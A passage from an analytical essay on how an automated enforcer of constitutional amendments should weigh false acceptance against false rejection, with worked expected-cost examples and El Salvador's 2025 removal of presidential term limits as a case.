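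The argument for fearing false acceptance more than false rejection is that those who benefit from it can prevent its correction. Landau and Dixon note in *Constraining Constitutional Change* that changes to a constitution's text are often hard to reverse, and that leaders have used them to extend their terms and weaken courts. A president who stays in office through a forged repeal can appoint the officials who will certify the next amendment. After a false rejection, by contrast, parliament can still vote again or send better evidence.

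That second chance helps little if the cause of the rejection persists. If the enforcer rejected a repeal because too many key holders had died, it would reject the next one too. The old rule might also be much worse than a term limit. An enforcer that failed to recognize the Nineteenth Amendment would have kept letting states deny women the vote, and those women could not have voted for politicians who might fix the problem.

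Excessive rigidity can also endanger the constitution itself. Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, warn that in newer democracies it may lead politicians to attack judges or scrap the constitution. People who had lawfully repealed a rule would have even more reason to scrap the constitution if a machine still enforced that rule. If they could not override the machine, its mistake would also bind later generations, who had no part in the dispute.

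Wrongly rejecting an amendment can also help a usurper. Suppose voters lawfully impose a term limit on a president who previously had none. If the enforcer rejects the change, the president can run again.

False acceptance is probably worse than false rejection when an amendment repeals an existing term limit, so a cost ratio of 20 is plausible there, but it would be a poor default for every amendment. Drafters should assign cost ratios to types of amendment in advance, because an enforcer that judged the harm of each amendment itself could block changes it disliked by demanding impossible proof.

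### Holding a decision

The old rule stays in force while the enforcer waits, so delay can be as harmful as rejection. Posner likewise treated refusing an injunction as a decision that can be wrong and cause irreparable harm.

Take the opening example after two independent checks have passed. The odds are now 100 to 9, so the repeal is about 92 per cent likely to be legitimate. If false rejection costs 1 and false acceptance costs 20, then:

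- accepting now has an expected cost of 0.083 × 20, or about 1.65;
- rejecting now costs 0.92 × 1, or 0.92;
- holding the decision until a court establishes the truth, with nominations still open, costs about 0.09, if a short delay does a tenth of the harm of a false rejection;
- holding it until after nominations close costs 0.92, the same as rejecting it.

Holding is by far the best choice if the court rules in time, and no better than rejection if it doesn't. Opponents of the repeal can therefore gain by prolonging the hearing, and the president's allies can gain by sending the repeal too late for a proper inquiry. A fixed timetable that starts well before nominations would weaken both tactics.

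### Graded responses

The enforcer could also treat the repeal as provisional. It might let the president onto the ballot while a court investigates, but require stronger evidence before the president can take office again. Suppose wrongly accepting the nomination would do only twice as much harm as wrongly refusing it, because a court could still remove the president later. The required likelihood ratio would then fall to 18. Two checks would be enough even with the 1 per cent shared risk, since together they give a ratio of 50.

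This works only if someone would reverse the first step. If there is a 50 per cent chance that no court would dare to disqualify a president who had just won an election, the average cost ratio rises to 11 and the required likelihood ratio to 99, which is well beyond what the two checks provide. Provisional acceptance is safer when reversal is automatic. For instance, the president's party could name a reserve candidate at the start, who would replace the president unless a court confirmed the repeal before ballots were printed.

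No bond could compensate a country for a stolen election. In the case Posner decided, by contrast, the plaintiff had posted a US$5 million bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proved wrong.

Some amendments deserve a longer wait because they weaken the checks on later ones, as one did in El Salvador. Amendments there used to need a simple majority in one legislature and two-thirds in the next, according to International IDEA's *Congress approves change to procedure for constitutional amendments* (2024). JURIST's *El Salvador constitutional amendment sparks international concerns over human rights* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the assembly ratified a change that lets a single legislature amend the constitution with a three-quarters majority. On 31 July the assembly removed presidential term limits by 57 votes out of 60, according to International IDEA's *Legislative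 Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025).

The assembly approved and ratified that second change in just over five hours. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) reports that the governing party's leader in the assembly held up two certificates as proof that the official gazette had published the text between the two votes. The newest edition on the gazette's website was a week old, and the site was still out of date at noon the next day. An enforcer that relied on the certificates would have accepted the amendment that night, while one that checked the website would have waited.

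If changes to the amendment rule could take effect only after another general election, the old procedure would have remained in force in July 2025. Removing the term limit would then have needed approval from the legislature due to be elected in 2027. The governing party might well have won that election and removed the limit anyway, but voters would have had a chance to stop it.

Many constitutions make some provisions harder to amend than others. Dixon (2022), in *Constitutional Designment and Amendment*, favours placing the core of democracy on a more protected tier and varying the time rules. She and Landau acknowledge that would-be autocrats can evade badly drafted tiers, and describe tiered designs as a speed bump or deterrent. A government could avoid every protected clause by replacing the whole constitution, or by presenting an amended one as new, so an enforcer should apply its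 strictest requirements to replacements too.

Referring the claim to a human body, such as a court, can add evidence from outside the enforcer's channels. Suppose three checks have passed under the 1 per cent shared risk, for a ratio of 91. A court that confirms every true claim and one false claim in ten would raise the ratio to about 910 if its errors are unrelated to the attack. If an attacker who controls the enforcer's channels also controls the court half the time, the ratio is about 179, just below the required 180.

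The body's independence therefore matters more than its expertise, which is why Pakistan's new constitutional benches would have been a poor choice. The body also needs a deadline and a default outcome if it fails to rule. A government could get its amendment approved by keeping the judges from meeting if silence counted as approval, and supporters of the old rule could block it the same way if silence counted as refusal. The default could depend on the amendment's tier. Silence would block changes to term limits, courts or the amendment rule, but allow other amendments that had passed the ordinary checks.
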